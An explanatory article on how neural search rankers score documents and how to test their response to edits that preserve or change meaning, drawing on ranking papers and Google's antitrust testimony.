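# Testing how neural search rankers respond to changes in a document's wording and meaning

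## How a search engine scores and orders documents

A search engine takes a query, the words a user types, and returns a list of documents ranked by estimated relevance. For decades, search engines estimated relevance by counting words, and later by combining those counts with other signals such as links and clicks. Since 2019, when Google and Microsoft both announced that they had put language models into web search, many engines have added a neural ranker, a neural network that takes a query and a document and returns a relevance score. Nobody specifies in advance how such a network should respond to a change in wording, so researchers test it by editing a document, scoring both versions against the same query, and comparing the change in score with the change a correct ranker would make. Interpreting that comparison requires knowing how the ranker computes the score.

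### From a million documents to ten results

In this field, a "document" is whatever unit the engine ranks, such as a web page, a news article or a single paragraph. To evaluate a ranked list, researchers collect relevance judgments. An assessor reads a document with a query in mind and labels it as relevant or not, or grades it on a scale. In their survey of the field, *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2021) emphasize that these labels are opinions, and they cite an overlap of about 60% between two assessors. Comparisons between systems are still surprisingly reliable, because a change of assessor shifts every system's scores but seldom changes the order of the systems. A judgment also records whether a text addresses what the user wanted to know, not whether the text is true.

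Running a large neural network over every document for every query would take too much computation, so search engines split the work into two steps. First-stage retrieval quickly selects perhaps a thousand candidates, usually by matching keywords against an index. A slower model then reranks them. Large engines add more steps. *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (Bruch, Lucchese and Nardini, 2023) describes a three-stage Yahoo system in which each machine passes on hundreds of thousands of candidates. The final scorer is the component whose score determines the order the user sees. It may be a neural ranker, or it may combine a neural ranker's score with many other signals.

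A reranker cannot recover a document that the first stage missed. In one setup that Lin and colleagues report, keyword retrieval put about 86% of the known relevant passages into its top 1,000, so the reranker never received the other 14%. An edit that deletes a query word can therefore exclude a document before any neural network scores it.

### BM25

The usual keyword formula is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. It scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, adjusted for how rare each word is and how long the document is:

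$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\log\frac{N-\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}{\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* that occur in both the query and the document *d*. *N* is the number of documents in the collection, df(*t*) is the number that contain *t*, and tf(*t*,*d*) is the number of times *t* occurs in *d*. The document's length is *l<sub>d</sub>*, and the average document length is *L*. Engineers set the constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *b*, commonly to 1.2 and 0.75.

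Take the query "xylitol dogs" and this fourteen-word document: "Xylitol is safe for humans but not for dogs. Many chewing gums contain xylitol." Suppose the collection holds a million documents averaging 56 words, of which 100 contain "xylitol" and 10,000 contain "dogs". The document is a quarter of the average length, so the bracketed term in the denominator is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375, and multiplying it by *k*<sub>1</sub> gives 0.525.

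- "Xylitol" occurs twice. Its rarity factor is log(999,900.5 / 100.5) = 9.205 and its frequency factor is 2 × 2.2 / (2 + 0.525) = 1.743. The product is 16.04.
- "Dogs" occurs once. Its rarity factor is log(990,000.5 / 10,000.5) = 4.595 and its frequency factor is 2.2 / 1.525 = 1.443. The product is 6.63.

The document scores 22.67, most of which comes from the rare word. Repeating a word raises the score, but by less each time. The second "xylitol" raises the frequency factor from 1.443 to 1.743, and the factor cannot exceed 2.2, however often the word appears. The document's other eleven words affect the score only by adding to its length. A page that calls the substance "birch sugar" throughout gets no score for "xylitol", even if its advice is good.

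### Learning to rank

Besides word counts, a search engine can use signals such as the links pointing to a web page, its title and its history of clicks. Learning to rank trains a model on relevance judgments (or on clicks) to combine such signals into one score. The resulting model, called a feature-based ranker, takes as input a list of numbers for each query and document pair, not the text itself. Bruch and colleagues describe one public benchmark with 136 features per pair and another with 700. BM25 is typically one of these features. Others include PageRank (a measure of importance computed from links), a spam score, the time users spent on the page and the number of slashes in its web address.

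By the early 2010s the standard method was gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree asks a chain of questions about the features, such as whether the title's BM25 score exceeds 8 and then whether the page has more than fifty incoming links, and ends in a number. Boosting builds hundreds of such trees in sequence, fits each new one to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up their numbers. The best-known version, LambdaMART, learns from pairs of documents. It turns the difference between their scores into a probability that the first deserves the higher place,

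$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}},$$

and penalises the model when that probability disagrees with the judgments. The penalty is heavier where swapping the two documents would do more damage to the list.

An edit to a document can affect a feature-based ranker's score only by changing the features computed from the text. If the ranker uses decision trees, a small change in a feature has no effect unless it crosses one of the trees' thresholds. Inserting "not" into a sentence, for example, makes the document one word longer and changes little else that the features measure.

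### Cross-encoders

A cross-encoder is a neural ranker that processes the query and one document together in a single pass. Nogueira and Cho (2019) introduced the first influential cross-encoder in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*. They adapted it from BERT, a language model Google had released three months earlier, and later writers call it monoBERT.

The input is one sequence: an opening marker, the query, a separator, the document and a second separator. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, the sum of three learned vectors that encode which token it is, whether it belongs to the query or the document, and its position in the sequence. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. Nogueira and Cho cut off whatever did not fit, so an edit beyond that point cannot change the score.

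The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 or 24 of them depending on the size of the model. In each layer an operation called attention mixes information between tokens. For every pair of tokens *i* and *j* it computes a weight

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot w_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_k\exp(u_i\cdot w_k/\sqrt{m})},$$

where *u<sub>i</sub>* and *w<sub>j</sub>* are vectors of length *m* that the layer derives from the two tokens' current vectors. Token *i* receives a blend of information from all the tokens, in proportion to these weights. Query and document share one sequence, so "dogs" in the query can draw on "dogs" in the document, on "not" two words before it, and on "puppies" if the document uses that word instead. Nothing in the attention formula refers to word order. Order enters only through the position part of each token's vector.

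After the last layer, the model keeps only the vector at the opening marker. A final small layer turns that vector into two numbers, for "relevant" and "not relevant", and converts them into a probability, which is the document's score. Some other cross-encoders produce a single number instead. The models in *Comparative Analysis of Lion and AdamW Optimizers for Cross-Encoder Reranking* (2025), some of them built on BERT's successor ModernBERT, convert that number to a value between 0 and 1, while those in *Rank-DistiLLM* (2024) use it unchanged. Because the scales differ, a drop of 0.1 may be large for one ranker and negligible for another.

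BERT arrives already trained to fill in missing words. What turns it into a ranker is further training on judged examples, and these nearly always come from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of 8.8 million short passages from web pages, with real questions from the logs of the Bing search engine. It has about 503,000 training questions with, on average, one passage per question that a person marked as relevant. For each labelled pair, training pushes the score *s* towards 1 if the passage is relevant and towards 0 if it is not, by minimising

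$$L=-\sum_{\text{relevant}}\log s_j-\sum_{\text{non-relevant}}\log(1-s_j).$$

The non-relevant examples are passages that BM25 retrieved for the question but nobody had marked as relevant, though some of them are surely good answers. They are separate passages, not edited copies of the relevant ones. Except by accident, the model never sees two versions of one passage that differ by a "not" or a digit, so training doesn't directly teach it that such a difference matters.

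Newer recipes keep this feature. *Rank-DistiLLM* describes the most effective one for MS MARCO as taking one relevant passage, adding seven that a strong retriever ranked highly, and training the model to give the relevant one the largest share:

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{d^+})}{\sum_{d}\exp(s_d)}.$$

Adding the same constant to every score leaves this loss unchanged. A model trained with it therefore learns which passages should rank above others, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

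None of this stopped monoBERT from working extremely well. The official MS MARCO measure is MRR@10: take one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, count zero if none appears in the top ten, and average over the questions. On the development questions Microsoft's BM25 ranking scored 0.167 and the best earlier neural system 0.278. The larger monoBERT scored 0.365. (BM25 figures themselves vary with the implementation. Lin and colleagues give 0.187 for another one on the same questions, so a report should say which it used.)

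### Scoring with a language model's words

BERT needs that extra final layer because it does not produce text. T5, another Google model, does, and Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, used its output words directly. Their ranker, monoT5, receives the word "Query:" and the query, then "Document:" and the document, then "Relevant:". Training teaches it to continue with "true" or "false". At ranking time nobody needs the word itself. The model assigns every word in its vocabulary a number, its logit, and monoT5 uses two of them:

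$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}}.$$

If the logits for "true" and "false" are 2 and −1, the score is 0.95. The comparison with "false" is essential because ranking by the logit of "true" alone gave results close to zero.

This score reflects the document's relevance, not the probability that the document is true. With plenty of training examples, "true" and "false" are just labels for relevant and non-relevant, and other words work about as well. When Nogueira and colleagues trained the model on the full data, MRR@10 was 0.355 with "true" and "false", 0.353 with "hot" for relevant and "cold" for non-relevant, and 0.358 with "apple" and "orange".

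An LLM reranker applies the same idea with a general-purpose large language model, often giving it written instructions but no training for ranking. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by how many documents the model compares at once. In pointwise methods, the model judges each document independently. It either judges whether the passage answers the query, with the probability of "yes" as the score, or grades the passage from 0 to 3 against written criteria. In pairwise methods, the model picks the better of two documents, which can take 4,950 comparisons for 100 candidates. In setwise methods, it picks the best of a small group, and a sorting algorithm uses these choices to build the ranking.

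Listwise methods put many documents into one prompt and ask a language model to list their identifiers in order of relevance. Long prompts degrade the result, so the model ranks the list in overlapping windows. RankZephyr, an openly available listwise model, takes 20 documents at a time and moves up ten places after each prompt, which makes nine prompts for 100 candidates. A tester has to handle this output differently because it gives positions without scores, and an edited document's position depends on which other documents shared its window.

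### Grading a ranked list

MRR looks only at the first relevant result. Where assessors have graded many documents per query, the usual measure is nDCG, normalized discounted cumulative gain. Each document contributes a gain that grows with its grade, divided by a discount that grows with its rank *i*:

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{2^{\text{grade}_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG}=\frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}.$$

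Suppose three documents A, B and C have grades 3, 1 and 0. Their gains are 7, 1 and 0, and the discounts for ranks one to three are 1, 1.585 and 2. The best order, A B C, has a DCG of 7 + 0.63 + 0 = 7.63. If a ranker returns B A C, the DCG is 1 + 4.42 + 0 = 5.42 and nDCG is 0.71. If it returns A C B, the DCG is 7.5 and nDCG is 0.98. Each list has one neighbouring pair swapped, but the swap at the top lowers the score about seventeen times as much. Some researchers use the grade itself as the gain, which raises the nDCG of B A C from 0.71 to 0.80. In nDCG@10, only the first ten results count.

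The standard sets for this measure come from the Deep Learning Track of TREC, a series of public evaluations that the US standards institute NIST organises. They use the MS MARCO passages but have many more judgments per query. The 2019 set has 43 queries and the 2020 set has 54, each with more than 200 graded passages. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran a range of rerankers on both sets, always on the same 100 candidates from BM25, and used the grade itself as the gain.

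| Ranker | Type | nDCG@10, 2019 | nDCG@10, 2020 | Median seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word-count formula | 0.497 | 0.488 | 0.08 |
| MiniLM | small cross-encoder | 0.732 | 0.679 | 0.13 |
| monoT5 (3 billion parameters) | "true"/"false" scoring | 0.722 | 0.696 | 4.56 |
| RankZephyr (7 billion parameters) | listwise LLM | 0.731 | 0.711 | 21.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, graded | pointwise LLM | 0.748 | 0.692 | 16.87 |

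GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so its row is a poor guide to what the large models of late 2026 could do. The small gaps between the neural rankers also mean little with so few queries. GPT-4o-mini leads in one year and comes third in the other. All the neural rankers score well above BM25, however, and MiniLM achieves this improvement in about an eighth of a second, which helps explain why supervised neural rankers of this kind remain the norm in production. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) describes a search system for physics papers that uses the same MiniLM model for reranking.

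### What happens to the score when the text changes

All these figures come from unmodified documents, so two rankers with the same nDCG could respond to the same edit in opposite ways.

Swapping two words in the xylitol document changes its first sentence to "Xylitol is safe for dogs but not for humans." Xylitol is poisonous to dogs, so following this advice could kill one. The BM25 score is still 22.67, because the formula contains only counts and lengths, and the swap changes none of them. For any query, reordering the document's words leaves its score unchanged.

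In a cross-encoder, the swap changes the input vectors of two tokens. That changes the attention weights in the first layer, hence the vectors that enter the second, and so on through a model with 110 million parameters or more. The score might fall, as a pet owner would want, but it might also hardly move, or rise because "safe for dogs" now appears as a phrase. Every step of the calculation is known, but the formula is compatible with all three outcomes. Lin and colleagues report that monoBERT's MRR@10 drops from 0.365 to 0.307 without the position vectors, so word order does matter to these models on average. In the same survey, they describe existing explanations of how BERT ranks as "incomplete, to some extent inconsistent, and largely unsatisfying". Since an average over thousands of questions doesn't show how the swap affects this sentence, someone has to score both versions to find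 out.

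## Finding out how much of the ranking the neural model decides

Scoring a document before and after an edit shows how a neural ranker responds to the edit, but whether a user would see a different list depends on how the search engine uses the score. In the benchmark runs by Ebrahimi and colleagues, the neural score alone set the order of the 100 candidates. A commercial engine may instead combine the neural score with many other signals, apply it to only thirty documents, or use a language model only to prepare training data. Each arrangement changes what a test of the neural ranker can show about the results page.

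### One edit, three outcomes

Suppose documents A and B compete for the same query. The neural ranker gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 3.0, and then an edit raises A's score to 3.5. The engine has also combined its other signals, such as links, clicks and freshness, into a single number for each document: 1.0 for A and 2.0 for B. Let the final score be a weighted sum,

$$S = w\,n + (1-w)\,o,$$

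where *n* is the neural score, *o* is the number for the other signals and *w* is the weight on the neural score.

| Ordering rule | A before the edit | A after the edit | B | First after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural score alone (*w* = 1) | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | A |
| *w* = 0.3, A's other signals at 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.75 | 2.3 | B |
| *w* = 0.3, A's other signals at 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.45 | 2.3 | A |

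The neural ranker responds identically in all three rows. A overtakes B only if the gain in its neural score exceeds the gap between the two final scores divided by the weight:

$$\Delta n > \frac{S_B - S_A}{w}.$$

In the second row, A needs a gain of 1.0 / 0.3 = 3.33, more than twice the 1.5 that the edit achieved. In the third row, A needs a gain of 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.0, so the edit is enough. With A's other signals at 1.0, the edit puts A first only if *w* is above two thirds.

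So an unchanged list is poor evidence that the neural ranker handled an edit correctly. If the edit had reversed A's advice from right to wrong and the neural score had still risen to 3.5, nobody looking at the list in the second row would have noticed. The same fault would show up in the ranking for any query where the competing pages had similar links, clicks and freshness, as pages near the top of a good list often do.

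The example also assumes that the edit doesn't change the other signals, but many edits do. Replacing "xylitol" with "birch sugar" might barely change a neural ranker's score, but it removes the keyword match.

### Google's account of its own ranking

Pandu Nayak, Google's head of search quality, testified about the company's ranking on 18 October 2023 as a defence witness in the US government's antitrust case (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)*, 2023). He said that a typical query matches millions of pages. Google retrieves tens of thousands of them from the index, cuts those to several hundred with lightweight scoring, and then uses its best scoring functions to choose the ten or so that the user sees.

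Google narrows the pool from tens of thousands of pages to a few hundred mostly without deep learning. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Afternoon Session)* (2023), Nayak listed under cross-examination the signals used for this: how well the page matches the topic, PageRank, the user's location, and Navboost, a record of which results people clicked for each query over the past 13 months. Deep learning models then adjust the scores of the remaining pages.

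For most of its history Google had no such models. Its engineers wrote the ranking functions by hand, and at most let a program learn some of the parameters, so that they could trace a bad result to its cause. In 2015 Google introduced RankBrain, a neural network that scores how relevant a document is to a query. Nayak called it the biggest improvement to search he could remember. RankBrain treated text as an unordered bag of words, so "dog bites man" looked much like "man bites dog". If it treats documents that way too, exchanging "dogs" and "humans" in the xylitol document should hardly change its score.

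DeepRank, which Google was using by 2019, applies BERT to ranking and so takes word order into account. Nayak described it as the largest improvement since RankBrain and gave the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy" as an example. The old system returned a page about filling prescriptions, while DeepRank led Google to return one about whether a friend or relative may collect them. This is evidence that DeepRank responds to a detail in the query, but weaker evidence about details in the page, because the example compares two different pages rather than two versions of the same page.

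A third model, RankEmbed, converts queries and documents into vectors separately and estimates relevance by how close the vectors are. Deep learning otherwise comes late in the ranking process, but RankEmbed also adds a few documents to the candidates that keyword retrieval finds. An edit could therefore make a page a candidate even if the page lacked the query's words.

Judge Amit Mehta asked how the models fit together, and whether each one replaced the last. Nayak replied that Google does not hand the ranking over to them. Their outputs are "additional signals", which a ranking function balances against each other and against signals such as page quality. Google again wanted to keep control, because deep learning systems are "much harder to understand". RankBrain also takes too much computation to run on hundreds of results. It adjusts only the top 20 or 30, so it does nothing for a page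 at position 150, however well an edit to that page suits the model.

Nayak was testifying for his employer in a trial where the value of Google's click data was in dispute, and it suited Google's case to say that ranking depends on many things besides clicks. But the government's lawyer produced an internal presentation from 2019, before the suit began, containing the same answer, that Google was not turning ranking entirely over to deep learning, and the same reason, "Still a black box". To that extent, the claim that neural models are not the sole scorer looks solid.

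Nayak did not say how much weight the models carry. He allowed that they might supply "very powerful signals", and said that DeepRank was taking over more of what RankBrain used to do. Even a neural score with a weight of 0.3 determines the order whenever the other signals tie, as the third row of the table shows.

### How the signals add up

More detail emerged in 2025, when the court was considering remedies. Nayak and another Google engineer, Hyung-Jin Kim, each explained the ranking system to James Allan, a professor serving as an expert in the case, with Google's lawyers on the call. The notes from these calls are heavily redacted, but they describe the arithmetic behind the ranking.

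According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Google uses over 100 raw signals and aggregates them into a smaller number of top-level signals. Each top-level signal is a linear combination of logarithms:

$$T_k=\sum_i c_{ki}\log x_i,$$

where the *x<sub>i</sub>* are raw signals and the *c<sub>ki</sub>* are weights that the notes do not give. During the call Nayak opened an internal debugging window. For each of the ten results of a query it listed the score on every top-level signal and a total called "Final IR". An insider with that window could see at once whether an edit had moved the neural signals, the keyword signals or both.

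Because of the logarithm, the effect of a change in a signal depends on the signal's starting value. If a neural output enters the sum as a raw signal, a rise from 2.0 to 3.5 adds log(1.75), or 0.56, while an equal rise from 20 to 21.5 adds only 0.07. A tester who used a fixed cut-off on the raw neural score would treat the two rises as equal.

The notes also describe each signal's effect on the ranking as monotonic, meaning that more of a signal always pushes a page in the same direction. An edit that raised one helpful signal and changed nothing else could therefore never lower the page in the ranking. This applies only to how signals affect the final score, so it doesn't constrain how the neural signal responds to the text.

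Kim explained why Google builds the rest by hand. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), almost every signal apart from RankBrain and DeepRank is "hand-crafted". Engineers study the data, usually fit a regression, and choose the curve and thresholds that turn a raw measurement into a signal. If something breaks, they know what to fix. (Kim thought Microsoft's heavier use of machine learning made Bing harder to repair, but that is a competitor's opinion, not a description from Microsoft.)

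In Kim's account, the basic relevance score depends mainly on anchors (links pointing to the page), body (the terms in the document) and clicks. A change of wording directly affects only the body, because anchors depend on other sites and clicks on users. Page quality, which Kim called "incredibly important", is largely a property of the site and seldom varies with the query. Rewriting a sentence therefore leaves a large part of the page's score unchanged, at least until users and other sites react.

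The neural part of the ranking may itself consist of several scores, so a tester who asks Google for "the neural score" might have to choose among them. Nayak reported that Google could decompose DeepRank's signals into ones that resembled the traditional signals, and that combining the two kinds gave better results. Kim mentioned a system called eDeepRank, which is meant to break language-model signals into components so that engineers can see what is happening.

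The 2023 testimony may no longer describe Google in late 2026. In January 2025 Google was rethinking its search stack "from the ground-up", with large language models in a more prominent role and computing time as one of the constraints. That was a plan, so it doesn't show what Google later launched.

A company may also rank documents differently in different products. The U.S. Department of Justice notes cite FastSearch as a demonstration of RankEmbed's quality, and the Gemini app uses FastSearch to find documents to base its answers on. This suggests that a neural score has more influence in FastSearch than on the ordinary results page. An edit that doesn't change a page's rank in web search might still change what Gemini retrieves.

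### Baidu's neural ranker, built to be blended

*Pre-trained Language Model based Ranking in Baidu Search* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a ranker that the Chinese search company Baidu put into its live engine at about the time Google was extending DeepRank's role. The ranker is based on ERNIE, Baidu's counterpart to BERT. Its main job is to assess relevance, but its score is used alongside separate modules for freshness, quality and authority.

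That requirement shaped the training. Scores from a loss that teaches only the order of documents, such as the *Rank-DistiLLM* loss, have no fixed zero, which makes them awkward to add to a freshness score. Zou and colleagues therefore kept a loss that compares pairs of documents and added a second term that ties each score *f* to a human grade *y*, from 0 for "bad" to 4 for "perfect":

$$\delta=\max\left\{\left[f-\left(\tfrac{y}{5}+0.1\right)\right]^2-0.01,\;0\right\}.$$

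The five grades have targets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Because of the subtracted 0.01, a score within 0.1 of its target adds nothing to the loss, so each grade gets a band 0.2 wide: 0 to 0.2 for "bad", 0.2 to 0.4 for "fair", and so on. If an edit moves a document from 0.75 to 0.55, a tester can tell that it lowered the document by roughly one grade, which a drop of 0.2 in an unanchored score wouldn't show. This training used about ten million graded pairs.

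Anchoring made the model slightly worse when it was judged alone. Baidu's offline measure, the number of document pairs in the right order divided by the number in the wrong order, fell from 3.068 to 3.065. In the live engine, the effects were mixed but mostly favourable. Professional annotators compared the new result lists with those of Baidu's previous ERNIE ranker, and the net share of comparisons that the new system won rose from 5.5% to 6.0% with anchoring. In a test that mixes two systems' results and counts clicks, the new system's advantage shrank from 0.58% to 0.14% on random queries but grew slightly on rare ones. Baidu accepted the marginally worse standalone ranking because the model worked better with the other components.

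A second design choice affects tests more drastically. Baidu's ranker receives only the query, the page's title and one sentence from the page, because running the full model over thousands of words would take too much time. A simple algorithm picks the sentence whose query words have the highest total importance. Using four sentences instead of one raised the offline measure from 3.07 to 3.11, but Baidu judged the gain too small to justify the extra computation.

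A page might contain the sentences "Can dogs eat xylitol? No, it can kill them." For the query "xylitol dogs", the question contains both query words and the answer contains neither. If no other sentence scores higher, the sentence picker sends the question to the neural model and discards the answer. Changing the answer to "Yes, it is harmless to them" would then leave the neural score unchanged, because the model would receive the same input. A pair test would record a failure to notice a reversal of meaning, but the usual explanation, that the network is insensitive to negation, would be wrong, and the sentence picker would be the part to fix.

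Conversely, adding a query word to a sentence far down the page may cause the algorithm to pick that sentence instead, and the score may then jump for reasons unrelated to the edit's meaning.

### Where a large language model decides, teaches or labels

Since then, search systems have adopted the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots, in very different roles. At one extreme, the model's score determines the final order. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane and Cunha, 2026) describes one such system, a chat assistant that recommends homes on QuintoAndar, a housing marketplace in Latin America. The system first turns the user's request into filters such as price and location, and the existing search engine retrieves matching listings. An LLM reranker then scores each listing from 0 to 1. The system sorts by that score, using the original retrieval score only to break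 ties, and shows the top five.

Here the assumption that the neural model is the final scorer holds almost exactly, and a listing's text strongly affects its rank. In one example, the query asked for a compact flat in São Paulo with a gym and laundry facilities in the building. One listing mentioned the laundry in its free-text description. It scored 0.95 and ranked first when the prompt included that description, but scored 0.65 and ranked fifteenth without it, outside the five results a user would see. The researchers chose this single case as an illustration, but an engine that gave the neural score little weight could hardly produce such a large change.

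In a trial with real users from 7 April to 8 May 2026, reranking raised the click-through rate by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%. It also added 4.2 seconds to the average response time and about 7% to the cost of running the model. Users of a chat assistant may tolerate a four-second delay, but the Google web search engine that Nayak testified about responds in a fraction of a second. This difference partly explains why the two companies use language models so differently.

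This reranker's prompt for each listing includes statistics about the whole set of candidates, such as the median price, so that the score can reflect whether a home is relatively expensive. This complicates a pair test, because editing one listing's price can change the prompt, and perhaps the score, of every other listing. A tester can either hold those statistics fixed to isolate the model's response or recompute them to reproduce what users would see.

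A cheaper arrangement keeps the large model out of the live system and trains a small one to imitate it, a method called distillation. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Distilling Large Language Models into BERT*, trained a large model to rank and transferred its skill to a BERT-like ranker, which has run in a commercial web search engine since February 2024. Part of their loss is of a type called margin MSE. For two documents *i* and *j*, it typically penalises the small model by

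$$\left[(t_i-t_j)-(s_i-s_j)\right]^2,$$

where *t* is the large model's score and *s* is the small one's. The small model thus learns how far apart two documents should be as well as which is better.

As with MS MARCO training, though, the examples may include few pairs that differ only by a negation or a number, so the small model may not learn to treat such pairs as the large one does. Testing the large model, which may be easier for an outsider to obtain, would then overstate how well the ranker that serves users handles such differences.

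In Apple's App Store, the language model influences the ranking even less directly. Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues (*Scaling Search Relevance*, 2026) had too few human judgments of whether an app fits a query, so they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to imitate the human judges. It scored 0.80 on a combined measure of precision and recall, against 0.38 for a model ten times larger without that training. It then labelled millions of query-app pairs, and Apple added these labels to the training data of its existing feature-based ranker.

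In a worldwide trial, the share of searches that led to a download rose by 0.24%, with the largest gains on rare queries, where clicks and downloads are too sparse to learn from. The trial shows that a language model can improve a ranking without scoring any documents at search time. If a developer rewrites an app's description today, the edit affects the app's position only through the features the production ranker computes. The labelling model can affect that position only later, by changing how Apple trains the ranker. Pair tests on the labelling model would be a sensible check on the labels, but they would not predict how the rewrite affects the app's ranking.

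### What to ask before testing a system

The first step is to establish which component sets the order of results and whether anything reorders them afterwards. Google's exhibits mention "twiddlers", which re-rank already selected results, and a separate system called Tangram arranges web results alongside maps, images and other features. As a result, the document with the highest final score can still appear below others on the screen.

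If the engine blends signals, the tester needs to know how much the neural score contributes. An operator who can't state a weight can measure the score's influence by giving every candidate the same neural score, sorting again, and counting the queries whose top ten changes. For an individual edit, the tester needs only the final scores of the neighbouring documents to calculate the neural gain that would move the edited document up one place, as in the example of A and B.

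A tester should also ask for the exact input the model receives for both versions of the document, after any truncation, summarising or sentence selection. If the two inputs are identical, the test has measured the preprocessing. The tester should also ask which documents reach the model, because a page outside RankBrain's top 20 or 30, or one that QuintoAndar's price filter removed, has no model score to compare.

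An edit can also change ranking signals other than the one being tested. Keyword matches and document length are easy to recompute, but other signals are harder to account for on a live engine. If a tester publishes the edited version at a new address, the new page has no links or click history, and it may rank below the original for that reason rather than because of its wording. Changing the original page in place keeps its links, but the search engine may treat the page as fresher, and competing pages may change before the engine crawls the new version.

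The operator should also confirm that the same version of every model scored both texts. Nayak testified that RankBrain needs regular retraining to keep up with new events, and retraining between the two measurements could change the score even if the edit had no effect.

Outsiders often can't get answers to these questions. They can still test an available neural ranker by itself and draw conclusions only about that ranker, or compare positions on the search engine's results page without claiming which component caused any difference. Testing the ranker alone isn't enough to show how the whole engine responds, because the weight *w*, the cut-off at 30 documents or the one-sentence summary might cancel the effect.

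## Choosing the edits and stating the correct response to each

Once a tester knows what text the neural ranker receives and how much its score matters, they next build the test set. Each entry holds a query, an original document, an edited version and an expected response, which states whether a correct ranker should keep, raise or lower the score. The tester has to write down the expected response before running the ranker, because afterwards it is easy to justify almost any change in score.

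A set made up only of harmless edits would reward the wrong thing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, call a ranker *f* robust if a quality measure *R*, such as nDCG over the top *K* results, changes little between the original test data *D* and altered test data *D*\*:

$$|R(f;D,K)-R(f;D^*,K)|\le\varepsilon.$$

If all the edits are harmless, a ranker that ignores them all gets a perfect result, even if it also ignores the word "not". The definition also requires correct relevance labels for the edited documents, and an edit that reverses a document's advice may make its old label wrong. So the set needs some edits that should change the score and some that should not, and someone has to decide which edits belong in each group.

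### Sorting edits by what they do to meaning

A semantic perturbation is a controlled edit defined by its effect on the document's meaning. An example is the query "how much xylitol is toxic to dogs" paired with the one-sentence document "As of 2026, xylitol is toxic to dogs above 0.1 g per kg of body weight."

| Effect on meaning | Edit | Edited document | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves it | Synonym | As of 2026, xylitol is poisonous to dogs above 0.1 g per kg of body weight. | Keep |
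| Preserves it | Paraphrase | As of 2026, more than 0.1 g of xylitol per kg of body weight will poison a dog. | Keep |
| Preserves it | Back-translation | Status 2026: xylitol is toxic for dogs from more than 0.1 g per kg body weight. | Keep |
| Changes it | Negation | As of 2026, xylitol is not toxic to dogs above 0.1 g per kg of body weight. | Lower if correctness counts, keep if only topic counts |
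| Changes it | Number | As of 2026, xylitol is toxic to dogs above 10 g per kg of body weight. | Same as for negation |
| Changes it | Date | As of 2006, xylitol is toxic to dogs above 0.1 g per kg of body weight. | Keep, or lower if freshness counts |
| Changes it | Entity | As of 2026, xylitol is toxic to cats above 0.1 g per kg of body weight. | Lower |
| Adds to it | Off-topic sentence | The original, then: The car park closes at six. | Keep or lower |
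| Adds to it | Query words | The original, then: Xylitol dogs. | Keep |
| Destroys it | Shuffled words | Weight toxic per 2026 dogs of kg xylitol above is as body to g 0.1 of. | Lower |
| Changes only style | Informal wording | Heads up: as of 2026, xylitol's toxic to dogs above 0.1 g per kg of body weight! | Keep |

Back-translation means using a translation program to translate the text into another language and back. The example imitates back-translation through German, and its English is slightly odd, as is usual with this method.

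These responses apply only to the neural ranker, because the synonym also removes a keyword match from the page, which the final scorer may count. The cat sentence also loses a keyword, "dogs", so even a word-counting formula lowers its score. "Xylitol is toxic to cats, but not to dogs" is a harder test because it keeps all the important query words.

### When meaning changes and relevance doesn't

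The table's entries for negations and numbers are tentative because relevance labels don't record whether a passage is true. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the scale used for recent TREC collections. A passage gets 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, 2 if the answer is unclear or buried, 1 if it seems related but doesn't answer the query, and 0 if it has nothing to do with the query. An assessor who doesn't know the toxic dose would give the 10 g version a 3, the same grade as the original.

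A tester can still require the ranker to favour correct answers, but nothing in the query indicates that 0.1 is right, so the model would need some toxicology from its training as well as the ability to detect a changed number. If the score doesn't change, the model may have failed to detect the edit, or it may have detected it but lacked the knowledge to rank one dose above the other.

It is better to choose a query that makes the correct response to an edit clear. For "xylitol toxicity in dogs 2026 guidance", a reader can tell without veterinary knowledge that the version dated 2006 is a worse match. For "sweeteners that are not toxic to dogs", inserting "not" turns a warning into an answer, though an untrue one, so a ranker judged on whether passages address the query should rank the negated version higher. The correct response therefore depends on both the edit and the query.

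Adding a query word can also improve a passage. Someone searching for xylitol may not know that it is also called "birch sugar", so inserting "(xylitol)" after the first "birch sugar" helps them, whereas adding the word to the end of a notice about car parks does not. A rule against ever raising the score when a query word is inserted would penalise a ranker for correctly scoring the birch sugar passage higher.

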